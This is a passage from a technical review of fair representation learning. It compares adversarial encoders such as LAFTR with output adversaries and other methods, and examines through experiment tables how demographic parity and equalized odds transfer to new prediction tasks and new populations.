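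The bound is not specific to representations. A reviewer made this objection to Zhao and Gordon's paper in comments that NeurIPS (2019) published, and added that Menon and Williamson had already quantified the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The objection matters for the comparison with adversarial debiasing because a bank that trains its own predictor for demographic parity faces the same lower bound on error. The bank can avoid this bound by choosing equalized odds instead, but a data owner without the labels cannot.

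### What the user gives up by not being trusted

McNamara and colleagues score a decision rule jointly on its accuracy on the target and how little it reveals about the group. The cost of mistrust, the loss compared with a trusted party, is the difference between the best score anyone could reach from the original records and the best from the cleaned ones. As in Maio and Chaintreau's model of a data broker, nothing is lost when the encoder merges only people whom the best rule would have treated alike. When similar records have similar chances of a positive label and of belonging to each group, the cost of mistrust is at most a constant times the average reconstruction error.

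McNamara and colleagues measured these quantities on Adult and on 7,214 criminal cases from Broward County, Florida, published by ProPublica. They trained the encoder without target labels, minimising the reconstruction error minus a weight times the loss of an adversary that predicted sex in Adult and race in the ProPublica data. Raising the weight reduced the largest gap that a user could produce, but increased the reconstruction error and the cost of mistrust. The error on the target task grew only slightly, and least on Adult. McNamara and colleagues suggest that other columns, uncorrelated with the group, were enough to predict the target.

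A later version, *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2019), traces the cost of mistrust and the protection against discrimination to the same restriction on users' decisions. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) makes the comparison with a trusted party precise for a single known task. Any classifier built on a fair representation is also a fair classifier of the original records, so the best fair classifier of the original records is at least as accurate. This result applies to the best possible classifiers. Adversarial training often falls short of them, so a trained encoder could still beat a trained single-task predictor in practice.

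## Transfer experiments that compare the two kinds of adversary

When LAFTR is trained for equalized odds, its bound covers only errors against the source label, not a user's errors on a new label. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether a representation adversary does better than an output adversary on target tasks. Madras and colleagues ran the most direct test, on Heritage Health. Oneto and colleagues later compared their multi-task method with LAFTR and with constraints on outputs, and LAFTR did much worse.

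### One encoder and ten insurance claims

The source task was to predict whether a patient's Charlson Index was above zero, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient was over 70. The data contain 46 condition labels, each recording whether a patient made a claim for a particular condition that year. Madras and colleagues used the ten most common as target tasks and kept them out of LAFTR's training.

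They trained the encoder on the full training set with the equalized odds adversary, no source classifier (α = 0), and a weight of 1 on each of the reconstruction and fairness terms. The encoder turned each patient into 20 numbers. They then froze the encoder, split the test set of about 20,000 patients into new training, validation and test portions, and trained and tested a small network for each target task.

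The patients in every portion come from the same data, so the experiment changes the label but not the population.

Madras and colleagues trained four other models for comparison:

- **Raw data:** a network that predicts the target label from the original records, with no fairness term.
- **Plain transfer:** a network trained to predict the Charlson label, whose internal features then serve as the representation.
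- **Fairness penalty:** the same, with a penalty on unfair Charlson predictions.
- **Output adversary:** the same, with an adversary that sees only the Charlson prediction and the true label, as in the method of Zhang and colleagues.

### Gaps on the target tasks

The table gives equalized odds gaps for seven of the ten tasks, and the average over all ten.

| Target task | Raw data | Plain transfer | Fairness penalty | Output adversary | LAFTR |
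|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurological (NEUMENT) | 0.419 | 0.419 | 0.332 | 0.450 | 0.199 |
| Acute respiratory (RESPR4) | 0.181 | 0.160 | 0.223 | 0.091 | 0.051 |
| Miscellaneous (MSC2A3) | 0.362 | 0.370 | 0.381 | 0.378 | 0.281 |
| Metabolic (METAB3) | 0.510 | 0.579 | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.439 |
| Skin and autoimmune (SKNAUT) | 0.324 | 0.125 | 0.205 | 0.315 | 0.155 |
| Other infections (INFEC4) | 0.106 | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.012 | 0.044 |
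| Trauma (TRAUMA) | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.019 |
| Average of all ten | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.232 | 0.249 | 0.158 |

LAFTR had the smallest gap on seven of the ten tasks and a smaller gap than the output adversary on nine. The output adversary's average gap was barely below the raw-data average. Using it to make the Charlson prediction fairer did almost nothing to make other predictions from the same network's internal features fairer.

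Madras and colleagues report that LAFTR improves on the raw-data baseline by about 20% on average, but the gaps they print imply about twice that. Averaging the percentage changes on each task gives a reduction of 41% for LAFTR, 6% for the output adversary and 7% for each of the other two transfer models. The results chart in their slides has an axis that runs down to −40%, which fits the larger number.

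Another method had a smaller fairness gap than LAFTR on three tasks. On metabolic claims, the fairness penalty's gap was only 0.003 smaller, and on skin and autoimmune claims, plain transfer's gap was 0.030 smaller. On infections, all four transfer models had small gaps, and the output adversary had the smallest. Madras and colleagues suspect that some tasks are easy to solve without using age as a proxy, so even an unconstrained model can be fair on them. The condition may also be rare, with the classifier predicting "no claim" for nearly everyone, which would produce a small gap whatever the representation contains.

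LAFTR was only slightly less accurate than the other models. Madras and colleagues call its loss "only marginally worse", but they report error only as an average over the ten tasks.

LAFTR's advantage did not simply increase with the similarity between source and target labels. Pouget and colleagues later measured how often four of these labels agree with the Charlson label. The metabolic label agrees for 70% of records, yet LAFTR reduced its raw-data gap by only 14%. The neurological label agrees for 63%, and LAFTR reduced its gap by 53%. The miscellaneous label agrees for 50%, which is what unrelated labels would give, and LAFTR reduced its gap by 22%.

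### How much the representations reveal about age

Madras and colleagues also trained a separate network to predict the age group from each representation and calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two age groups.

| Representation | Accuracy in predicting age group | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transfer | 78.7% | 0.011 |
| Fairness penalty | 78.4% | 0.0014 |
| Output adversary | 78.6% | 0.0011 |
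| Output adversary, with reconstruction | 78.7% | 0.000034 |
| LAFTR | 76.1% | 0.000027 |

Always guessing the larger age group is right for about 74% of patients. A network trained to predict age group from the representation beats that guess by 4.7 percentage points under both plain transfer and the output adversary with reconstruction, so that adversary removed no detectable information about age. LAFTR reduces the network's advantage to 2.1 points, which is a little over half of the advantage removed but a difference of only 2.6 points.

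That difference is probably larger than sampling error, which would be about half a point if accuracy was measured on a third of the 20,000 patients. Madras and colleagues report a single figure for each model, so we don't know how much the difference would vary between training runs.

A more serious problem is that accuracy is a poor guide to fairness when one group is almost three times as large as the other. A network could reach 76.1% by classifying every patient in the larger group correctly and 8% of the smaller one. Its score as a parity adversary would then be 1.00 + 0.08 − 1 = 0.08. It could also reach 76.1% by classifying about 90% of the larger group and 37% of the smaller one correctly, for a score of 0.27. A user who copied that second network's guesses would produce a demographic parity gap of 0.27. The published accuracy is consistent with both cases, so an owner cannot use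 it to calculate a limit on unfairness.

Some leakage was also to be expected because LAFTR's adversary in this experiment targeted equalized odds, which lets the representation reveal age as far as the Charlson label does. Training against a parity adversary would have penalized that information too. Madras and colleagues report similar transfer results with their other adversaries, but the recovery figures above are for equalized odds only.

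The MMD column would have been misleading by itself. Adding reconstruction to the output adversary cut the MMD by a factor of about 30, to nearly the same value as LAFTR's, without making age any harder to predict. Scale may be part of the explanation, because a network can shrink all the numbers in a representation, which reduces an MMD with a fixed kernel width but leaves the information intact.

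### What else differed between the models

Madras and colleagues conclude from the results that letting the adversary see the representation gives a practical gain. But LAFTR's encoder learned to reconstruct records and had no source classifier, while the networks with a penalty or an output adversary learned to predict the Charlson label, so some of LAFTR's advantage could come from reconstruction. The experiment did not include an encoder trained to reconstruct without an adversary, which would have separated the two effects. The output adversary with reconstruction is a partial control, but the table of equalized odds gaps has only one column for the output adversary and does not indicate which version it holds.

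Zhang and colleagues also did not design the output adversary to produce reusable features, so a poor result from reusing a model's internal features is not evidence against their method itself. A bank that had the target labels would train a new predictor and adversary on them, but Madras and colleagues did not include that model. Their only baseline that learns directly from the target labels has no fairness term, so the experiment does not show how LAFTR compares with adversarial debiasing used as intended.

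They also gave every model that needed a fairness weight the same value, 1. The weight multiplies a different quantity in each model, so equal weights do not mean equal pressure towards fairness. On Adult they varied the weight and plotted the whole trade-off, but for the transfer experiment they report only one point per method and do not show how much the results vary across runs. One encoder serves all ten target tasks, so a lucky training run would help on many of them at once. Winning on nine of the ten is therefore weaker evidence than nine wins in independent experiments.

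### Schools, exams and films

Oneto and colleagues compared their shared linear representation to a multi-task model with fairness constraints on its outputs, to LAFTR, and to the adversarial method of Edwards and Storkey. They used three datasets, with gender as the sensitive attribute in each. The School data contain the London exam results. The University of Genoa data describe 5,000 students who enrolled in 2017–2018, with 35 attributes each, and the task is to predict grades at the end of the first semester. MovieLens contains 100,000 ratings that 943 people gave to 1,682 films.

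In each of 30 repetitions, Oneto and colleagues held out one task at random. They learned a representation from the other tasks, froze it, and trained the last layer on 70% of the held-out task's data. They measured error and the parity gap on the other 30%. The results below are for models that did not receive gender as an input. Each cell gives the error, then the gap.

| Dataset | Output constraints | LAFTR | Edwards and Storkey | Oneto and colleagues |
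|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | 15.64 / 0.032 | 16.43 / 0.044 | 17.21 / 0.041 | 14.84 / 0.022 |
| University of Genoa | 16.21 / 0.021 | 21.98 / 0.029 | 27.31 / 0.033 | 16.97 / 0.015 |
| MovieLens | 19.20 / 0.025 | 21.21 / 0.031 | 20.12 / 0.030 | 20.30 / 0.016 |

Oneto and colleagues' method had the smallest gap on every dataset but the lowest error only on School. Constraints on outputs gave lower error on Genoa and MovieLens, but their gaps were 40% to 60% larger. When the models could use gender as an input, Oneto and colleagues' method had the lowest error and the smallest gap on all three datasets.

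Output constraints also beat LAFTR on both measures in every row. On Heritage Health, by contrast, a fairness penalty on the source predictions transferred badly. One likely reason for the difference is the number of source tasks. A model that satisfies an output constraint on 138 schools has to keep 138 combinations of its shared features fair, which leaves less room for unfairness on a new school, whereas a single Charlson prediction constrains only one combination. Oneto and colleagues do not explain how they adapted LAFTR, which takes one source label, to data with many tasks.

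Oneto and colleagues also restricted LAFTR to linear activations because their own method learns linear models. This makes the comparison more even in one sense, but it removes most of the benefit of LAFTR's neural networks, since a linear encoder can only compute weighted sums of the input columns. If the adversary was linear too, it could detect only a difference between the groups' means, which their method sets to zero by solving equations. LAFTR would then have been approximating the same condition through alternating gradient steps.

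The competing neural-network methods may also have been poorly tuned. Oneto and colleagues describe a grid search over the regularisation strength λ and the size of the representation, but mention no search over the adversary's weight or the learning rate. On the Genoa data, LAFTR's error was 21.98, higher than the 21.45 they got by fitting the held-out exam separately, with no shared representation or fairness constraint. LAFTR gained nothing from the other exams, so it was probably not working as intended.

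### Reading the parity gaps

Oneto and colleagues measure the gap in these tests by finding, for each possible output value, the difference between the shares of men and women who receive it, then averaging over the values. With two possible outputs, this average equals the usual demographic parity gap, which is the difference in approval rates, but with more outputs it is smaller. MovieLens has five possible ratings, so turning predicted ratings into a yes-or-no decision could produce a gap of up to 5/2 times the average, which is 0.04 for the method of Oneto and colleagues and about 0.08 for LAFTR.

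Schools in the School data have about 110 students on average, so 30% of one school is about 33 people. If a predictor ignored gender and spread its outputs evenly over ten values, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 0.08 between 17 boys and 16 girls. Oneto and colleagues report 0.022, with a standard deviation of 0.001 over 30 repetitions. Predictions that bunched around a few values could explain the small average, but so little variation between randomly chosen schools is surprising.

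The experiments compared models with and without the fairness constraint in eight settings on each dataset, which varied whether the model was single-task or multi-task, whether the tasks were old or new, and whether gender was an input.

| Dataset | Error added by the constraint | Parity gap removed by the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| School | 1.07 in all eight settings | 0.066 in all eight |
| University of Genoa | 1.37 in seven settings, 1.36 in one | 0.060 in all eight |
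| MovieLens | 2.12 in all eight settings | 0.112 in all eight |

Separate averages of 30 random runs should not agree to the second or third decimal place, especially when the reported standard deviations of the errors range from about 0.3 to 2. Oneto and colleagues do not comment on the pattern. For MovieLens on the original tasks without gender as an input, the gap of their method is also 0.000 in one table and 0.007 in another, with the same error. The numbers for their method on new tasks come from the same set of results, so the margins over LAFTR deserve little weight until somebody repeats the experiment.

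### Reruns by other groups

In each of the two papers, the researchers ran the competing methods themselves and ranked their own method first. Comparing results across separate papers can't settle which method is better, because small differences in data preparation affect the results so much. Han and colleagues found that the accuracy reported for the Adult dataset varied by as much as 0.17 between earlier papers.

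The closest independent check is *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric* (2022), which proposes replacing the adversary network with a single sigmoid unit. The paper reports a rerun of LAFTR on five of the same ten target tasks, also with an age threshold of 70, averaged over five random runs. It measures demographic parity instead of equalized odds. Each cell gives accuracy, then the demographic parity gap.

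| Target task | No fairness term | LAFTR | Sigmoid method |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEUMENT | 0.759 / 0.302 | 0.730 / 0.170 | 0.728 / 0.138 |
| ARTHSPIN (joints and spine) | 0.695 / 0.062 | 0.690 / 0.047 | 0.692 / 0.036 |
| RESPR4 | 0.730 / 0.011 | 0.727 / 0.009 | 0.727 / 0.003 |
| MSC2A3 | 0.665 / 0.110 | 0.642 / 0.103 | 0.646 / 0.055 |
| METAB3 | 0.669 / 0.093 | 0.662 / 0.091 | 0.664 / 0.084 |

LAFTR reduced the gap on all five tasks, by 19% on average, and lost between 0.3 and 2.9 percentage points of accuracy. As in the original experiment, it helped most with neurological claims and very little with metabolic ones. A user would hardly notice the reduction on the metabolic and miscellaneous tasks. The sigmoid method had a smaller gap than LAFTR on every task with about the same accuracy, so a representation adversary as large as LAFTR's may be unnecessary. The comparison did not include an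 output adversary.

Two later reruns are less favourable to LAFTR. When Luo and colleagues moved from the Charlson label to predicting age, LAFTR exceeded their limits on the parity gap more often than it had on the Charlson task. They suggest that the encoder's fairness had overfitted to the source task. *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025) reports that LAFTR's accuracy fell considerably on the Charlson task and attributes this to unstable adversarial training.

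*Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (2020) used the transfer design of Madras and colleagues, with five claim labels as targets, and its representations transferred well. But it tested a different guarantee, that similar individuals get similar treatment, so it provides no evidence about the two kinds of adversary. The benchmark by Han and colleagues includes both kinds, but only on single tasks. The evidence that a representation adversary does better than an output adversary on new tasks therefore still comes from one experiment, by LAFTR's designers.

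## Tests on target tasks and populations unlike the source

The Heritage Health experiment by Madras and colleagues changed the label but kept the same pool of patients, and it used the ten most common insurance claims as target tasks. Later studies chose their target tasks more deliberately, and others tested a trained model in a different state, hospital or country. Most of the studies of new populations tested ordinary predictors, so they give only indirect evidence about shared representations.

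### Choosing tasks that can expose a poor encoder

Pouget and colleagues built the TransFair benchmark as an alternative to testing only on the source task, where an encoder that keeps a single bit scores as well as a much richer one. The single bit even has an advantage, because a user can do only four things with it (always say yes, always say no, copy it or reverse it), which lets the owner estimate the worst possible gap very accurately. An owner who compared encoders only on the source task would therefore have good reason to choose the single bit.

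TransFair has four criteria for a dataset and its tasks:

- The dataset is large enough to train and test modern models, and it has at least one target task besides the source task.
- It has a recognised sensitive attribute that matters for every task. A model with no fairness measure should have a demographic parity gap between 0.05 and 0.5. Below that range there is little to correct, and above it fairness may cost too much accuracy.
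- At least one target label is nearly unrelated to the source label.
- Every task is of moderate difficulty. A model with no fairness measure should be right for 70% to 90% of people, and should beat a constant guess by more than five percentage points.

Two datasets met the criteria after Pouget and colleagues filtered their candidate labels. The accuracies and gaps below are for the model with no fairness intervention.

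| Task | Agreement with source label | Accuracy | Accuracy of a constant guess | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Census, California (sex)** | | | | |
| Income above $50,000 (source) | 100% | 80.0% | 64.2% | 0.065 |
| Earnings | 86.3% | 84.2% | 77.9% | 0.066 |
| Income above $30,000 | 81.0% | 80.1% | 54.7% | 0.055 |
| Commuting time | 59.3% | 72.7% | 59.5% | 0.066 |
| Weeks worked | 54.5% | 82.1% | 73.0% | 0.054 |
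| **Heritage Health (age)** | | | | |
| Charlson Index above zero (source) | 100% | 75.1% | 68.0% | 0.358 |
| Metabolic claims | 70.3% | 78.4% | 65.1% | 0.394 |
| Neurological claims | 63.3% | 81.4% | 71.4% | 0.242 |
| Joint and spine claims | 61.9% | 79.4% | 67.9% | 0.174 |
| Miscellaneous claims | 50.0% | 78.4% | 61.9% | 0.201 |

Agreement is the share of people for whom the two labels are the same. Pouget and colleagues read 50% agreement as a sign that the labels are independent, but independent labels agree exactly half the time only if one of them splits people evenly. With the base rates in the table, a miscellaneous label unrelated to the Charlson label would agree with it for 54% of patients if both labels had the same more common answer, and for 46% if they didn't. The observed 50% is close to both. For weeks worked, the two figures are 57% and 43%, so agreement of 54.5% could mean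 almost no relation or a moderate one.

The census tasks also have little unfairness to remove, since their gaps only just pass the second criterion. Heritage Health is the more demanding test.

### How five encoders performed

Pouget and colleagues tested five methods: Fair Normalizing Flows, the sigmoid method, FARE (which sorts people with a decision tree), and CVIB and FCRL (which penalise an estimate of the group information instead of training an adversary). All five learned from the source label, with no reconstruction loss. For every task, they then trained a small neural network five times to predict the label from the frozen representation, and reported the average accuracy and, cautiously, the largest of the five gaps.

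All the methods performed reasonably well on target tasks close to the source, such as earnings and metabolic claims, but noticeably worse on weakly related or unrelated tasks. On Heritage Health, some of the supposedly fair representations led to larger gaps between groups than the model with no fairness intervention. FARE looked best on the source tasks, but the sigmoid method did as well or slightly better on others, such as commuting time.

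An encoder can only remove information, but it can still make a gap larger, because a classifier that has lost the useful columns may rely on whatever group information remains. Suppose two groups are the same size, 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 have some condition, and one column of the raw records identifies those people exactly. A model that uses this column has a gap of 0.20. Now suppose an encoder drops the column and leaves only a bit that is 1 for 70% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 but is otherwise unrelated to the condition. The most accurate rule is then to predict the condition whenever the bit is 1, which is right for only 54% of people and has a gap of 0.40.

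Demographic parity does not depend on the label, so an encoder that had hidden age would have produced small gaps on all five Heritage Health tasks. The large gaps mean that these encoders left some information about age in their representations. On the source task, this information added little to the gap, probably because the classifier relied on more predictive features.

### Reconstruction, and a control

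Pouget and colleagues then trained three of the methods to reconstruct the records rather than predict the source label. FARE had no reconstruction version, so they wrote one that favours tree branches containing similar people.

The change clearly helped FARE on target tasks that had little to do with the source label, and hurt it on those that resembled the source. The sigmoid method and CVIB improved only a little on some tasks, including weeks worked, and their representations were still of little use for predicting miscellaneous claims. On the same health data, Madras and colleagues had found that LAFTR did better with reconstruction alone than with a source classifier, so the effect seems to depend on the method as well as the task. Pouget and colleagues suggest that a mixture of the two losses might do better than either, but they tested each loss only on its own.

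With reconstruction, FARE also lost its main attraction, a limit the owner can calculate on the unfairness of any downstream classifier. The original version uses at most 200 leaves, the endpoints of the tree, and everyone in a leaf gets the same representation. The new version used up to 12,800 leaves to preserve more of each record, but the owner generally can't calculate the limit above 200.

The poor results on unrelated tasks came from the transfer, not from the difficulty of solving those tasks fairly. Pouget and colleagues showed this by training FARE directly on each target label. It then reached a reasonable trade-off between accuracy and fairness on every task, including commuting time and miscellaneous claims, where all the transferred representations had done badly. The advantage of direct training over transfer generally grew as the target label became less like the source label.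 A user who has the target labels and wants a fair result has good reason to train on them.

Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark covers only two datasets, one fairness metric, and one kind of downstream classifier, a network with a single hidden layer. A stronger classifier might recover more of the group information. The five methods do not include LAFTR or a predictor with an output adversary, so the TransFair results do not show which kind of adversary transfers better.

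### Training on invented tasks

If one source task is too narrow, an owner might train on many. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* does this with artificial datasets. A tabular foundation model is a network that learns from many datasets and can then make predictions on a new one from labelled examples in its input, with no further training. For each artificial dataset, the training procedure picks a random column as the sensitive attribute. The network learns to predict the label while an adversary tries to recover that column from the network's internal features.

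The resulting model, FairTFM, was tested on 120 census tasks, which combine five labels, three sensitive attributes and eight states. None of these tasks were in its training data. Its fairness gaps were 32% to 75% smaller than those of the strongest model without a fairness intervention, and its accuracy was 2% to 11% lower. Results were similar on 12 tasks from six other datasets. When age was the sensitive attribute, conventional models constrained for fairness separately on each task had better trade-offs than FairTFM between accuracy and both equalized odds and equal opportunity.

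This is encouraging evidence that fairness can carry over to new labels, populations and even sensitive attributes. But FairTFM's users supply the target labels and mark the sensitive attribute in their examples, so a user who doesn't want fair predictions could mark a non-sensitive column instead. The method is therefore closer to adversarial debiasing without the retraining than to a representation that an owner can release to strangers.

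### From one state or year to another

In TransFair, the target records come from the same population as the source records. Ding and colleagues varied the population by using the census data state by state. They trained gradient-boosted trees, a strong standard method for tabular data, to predict whether a person's income was above $50,000, and measured the demographic parity gap between white and Black people.

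The same fairness method had very different effects in different states, even when it was trained and tested on data from the same state. The prototype method of Zemel and colleagues reduced the gap by 10% in some states and hardly at all in others. Adjusting the approval thresholds for each group lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by close to 5% in others.

Ding and colleagues then trained a model in one state and tested it in the other 49. Accuracy and fairness could each improve or worsen. Thresholds set to achieve parity in the training state often failed to achieve it in another. They tested the unconstrained model and the adjusted thresholds but not the prototype method, so the results are only indirect evidence about encoders. Still, the thresholds failed because the distribution of people within each group differed between states, and that difference would affect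 an encoder too.

Time mattered much less. Models that learned from national data for 2014 lost a little accuracy on each later year up to 2018, while their parity gaps stayed almost constant. This held for the prototype method as well, although a stable gap is less reassuring if the method barely reduced it to begin with. The national figures for 2018 suggest that this was the case. They also compare one national model with a separate model for each state:

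| Method | National: accuracy | National: gap | By state: accuracy | By state: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness measure | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| Prototype method | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
| Adjusted thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

The national prototype encoder reduced the gap by about one point but lowered accuracy by three. Separate encoders for each state did better on both measures, which is a practical reason to fit an encoder to the population it will be used on. The settings, which Ding and colleagues copied from a software tutorial for the Adult dataset, may partly explain the weak results.

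### From one clinic to another

Medical data can shift more than census data do between states. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, tested two models, neither of which uses a fair representation, each on a population other than the one it was trained on.

Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to diagnose skin conditions from photographs and basic patient information, using 12,024 cases from a teledermatology service in two US states. They trained it ten times and measured accuracy by how often the right diagnosis was among its first three guesses. On other cases from the same service, the largest accuracy difference between age groups was 1.05 percentage points, small enough to call the model fair. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest difference was 12.86 points.

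The other model uses the first 24 hours of data to predict whether a patient will stay in intensive care for more than three days. The source was 17,641 patients in the general units of a Boston hospital, and the target was 10,442 patients in its two cardiac units. The accuracy difference between the sexes grew from 1 point in the source to 2.7 in the target. The largest difference between age groups was about 7 points in both, so its size alone doesn't show that the model did relatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and relatively well for them in the cardiac units.

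Schrouff and colleagues also tested what had changed between source and target. They drew a diagram of which variables cause which others, then tested each variable for a difference after balancing its causes. In the skin data, every variable had changed. The Colombian patients were older, three conditions had different frequencies among people of the same age and sex, and the photographs differed. For women over 65 with the same diagnosis, the median number of photographs per case was three in the US data and five in the Colombian data. In the hospital data, the tests found changes in the patients' age and sex, other illnesses and treatments.

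When so much changes between source and target, adjusting a model for fairness on source data can make it less fair on target data. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the intensive-care predictions to equalize odds between age groups. In the general units, which were the source, the equalized odds gap dropped to about 0.00001 and the accuracy difference fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, which were the target, the same adjustment raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy difference to 11.4 points. Adjusting for demographic parity instead made the cardiac gap slightly worse.

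These adjustments change the outputs of one predictor, whereas an encoder changes a predictor's inputs. But a parity encoder's guarantee also depends on each group's data having the same distribution in the target as in the source. The tests that Schrouff and colleagues propose need only a small sample from the target, which a data owner could ask a user to provide before releasing anything. A small sample will miss some shifts, so finding none would be weak evidence that there are none.

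### When only the base rates move

Real shifts combine several changes, so it is hard to tell which one caused the harm. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) changed the share of positive labels in one group without otherwise changing the records of positive or negative people. They trained encoders with Fair Normalizing Flows on data with equal base rates, then tested them on versions with up to 75% of one group's positive examples removed.

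With encoders trained for demographic parity, the parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19 as the base rates separated. With encoders trained for equalized odds, the equalized odds gap stayed small (0.05 before the shift and 0.03 after), but the parity gap rose from 0.01 to 0.32.

A small example shows the same effect. Suppose a representation is a single bit that is 1 for 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. If half of each group repays, the bit is 1 for 50% of each group, and a bank that approves people whose bit is 1 has no parity gap. Now suppose the bank expands into a region where only 20% of group 1 repays, while half of the other group still does. The bit is 1 for 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32% of group 1, so the gap is 0.18. The error rates have not changed, because the bit is still 1 for 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups.

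Equalized odds therefore still holds under this kind of shift, but parity, which holds under a change of task, does not. A data owner has to choose which change to protect against, and neither condition covers an insurer whose customers and prediction task both differ from the source. The equalized odds result also requires positive and negative cases to look the same in both places, which was not true of the photographs from Colombia.

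### Using a little target data

A model's owner who can get some labelled data from the target population, including the sensitive attribute, might correct the model during transfer. Schumann, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried this for false positive rates in *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains*, partly because of conflicting evidence. Madras and colleagues had found that fairness transferred to new tasks, while an earlier study by Lan and Huan had found that fairness fell in a new domain as accuracy rose.

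Schumann and colleagues prove a bound for this metric similar to the one that adds each group's shift to the source gap. The bound depends only on people with a negative label, and it weights the two groups equally, however small one of them is. A method that matched the whole source and target populations could leave a minority poorly matched, because a small group has little effect on the overall distance.

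Schumann and colleagues trained a linear classifier on artificial source data with 900 points in the majority group and 100 in the minority, with positives above negatives in both groups. They then moved only the minority points in the target data. When they swapped the minority's positives and negatives, the false positive rate was close to 0% for the majority and close to 100% for the minority. With smaller shifts, the gap in false positive rates stayed close to the theoretical limit.

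The experiments on real data used Adult and ProPublica's data on criminal cases. The model had penalties on the source gap and the target gap, and a third penalty that made its predictions for people with a negative label similar in source and target. The experiments used 1,000 people from each source group and between 50 and 1,000 from each target group. The table gives the smallest gap in false positive rates that each version achieved on the target, averaged over 30 runs.

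| Data and direction | Target sample | Source penalty only | Target penalty only | Both | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex to race | 50 | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| | 1,000 | 0.038 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Adult, race to sex | 50 | 0.061 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| | 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| Criminal cases, sex to race | 50 | 0.027 | 0.041 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
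| | 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.021 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Criminal cases, race to sex | 50 | 0.040 | 0.070 | 0.035 | 0.019 |
| | 1,000 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.018 |

The third penalty helped most when target data were scarce. On Adult, it no longer helped with 1,000 people per group, where directly correcting the target gap did as well or better. Reducing the gap between the sexes on Adult also somewhat reduced the gap between races, without any added correction for race.

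However, the source and target here are sex and race in the same dataset, so the experiment tests a change of sensitive attribute, not a move to a new population. The figures are the best results over many penalty weights, and on Adult the standard deviations are often as large as the differences between methods. For stability, Schumann and colleagues applied the penalties to the model's predictions rather than its internal features, so the method corrects one predictor and does not produce a representation that can be shared.

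### When accuracy matters most

In medical diagnosis, equal treatment at the price of worse predictions for everyone is usually a bad bargain. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, ask whether a fair representation can improve predictions for the disadvantaged group, or at least do no harm. They call a representation effective if it removes group information that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if it retains everything in the record that helps predict the label in the test data. They argue that it cannot be both when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data:

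1. They divide the record into features of the disease and features of the group. Ordinary training keeps group features only if they help predict the label once the disease features are known. An effective representation therefore requires training data in which they do help.
2. A representation that hides the group must ignore the group features. It can be harmless only if those features add nothing in the test data.
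3. If the two datasets have the same distribution, the group features cannot both help and add nothing.

The second step is too strong, because an encoder can use the group features to cancel a difference between the groups, as the fair score did in Zhang and colleagues' simulation. Suppose true severity has the same distribution in both groups, but one group attends a clinic whose scanner adds 1 to every measurement of severity. Subtracting 1 from that clinic's measurements hides the clinic and loses nothing that helps predict the disease. A representation can then be effective and harmless on the same distribution. Still, no encoder can add information, so on such data a predictor that uses a fair representation can at best match the best predictor that uses the whole record.

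The experiments support the narrower claim. Jones and colleagues tested eleven combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, using five datasets of chest X-rays, skin images and eye scans. They compared ordinary training with an adversarial method and a method that matches the groups within each label. They did 660 training runs, covering several versions of the data and five random seeds. When the training and test images came from the same unaltered data, the adversarial method was about as accurate as ordinary training or less accurate for both groups in all eleven combinations.

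Jones and colleagues then damaged the training data for one group in three ways and tested on undamaged data. They blurred the images of half the group's positive patients, removed half of its positive patients, or labelled half of them as healthy. Fair representations helped the damaged group only after blurring, and only on datasets where a model can easily tell the group from the image. They helped little after the other two kinds of damage. Where the group was hard to recognise, fair representations made predictions considerably worse for both groups. The researchers suggest that the signs of group and disease are entangled in such images, so removing one damages the other.

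The tests relied on artificial damage and on the assumption that the original images were unbiased, which real medical data rarely are. Jones and colleagues see no easy way to fix this, because a proper test needs biased training data and unbiased test data, and anyone who had unbiased data could train on them instead.

Parikh and colleagues measured how much is lost when base rates differ. They removed half of the positive examples from the group with the lower base rate in five tabular datasets, then trained and tested on the altered data. They scored predictions by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

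| Dataset | AUC: no constraint | AUC: parity encoder | AUC: equalized odds encoder | Equalized odds gap: no constraint | Equalized odds gap: parity encoder | Equalized odds gap: equalized odds encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
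| Taiwan credit | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Compas | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The parity encoders lowered AUC by 0.07 to 0.19 and widened the equalized odds gap on four of the five datasets. The equalized odds encoders lowered AUC by at most 0.03 and narrowed the gap on four. The exception was Communities and Crime, where one subgroup had fewer than 80 records.

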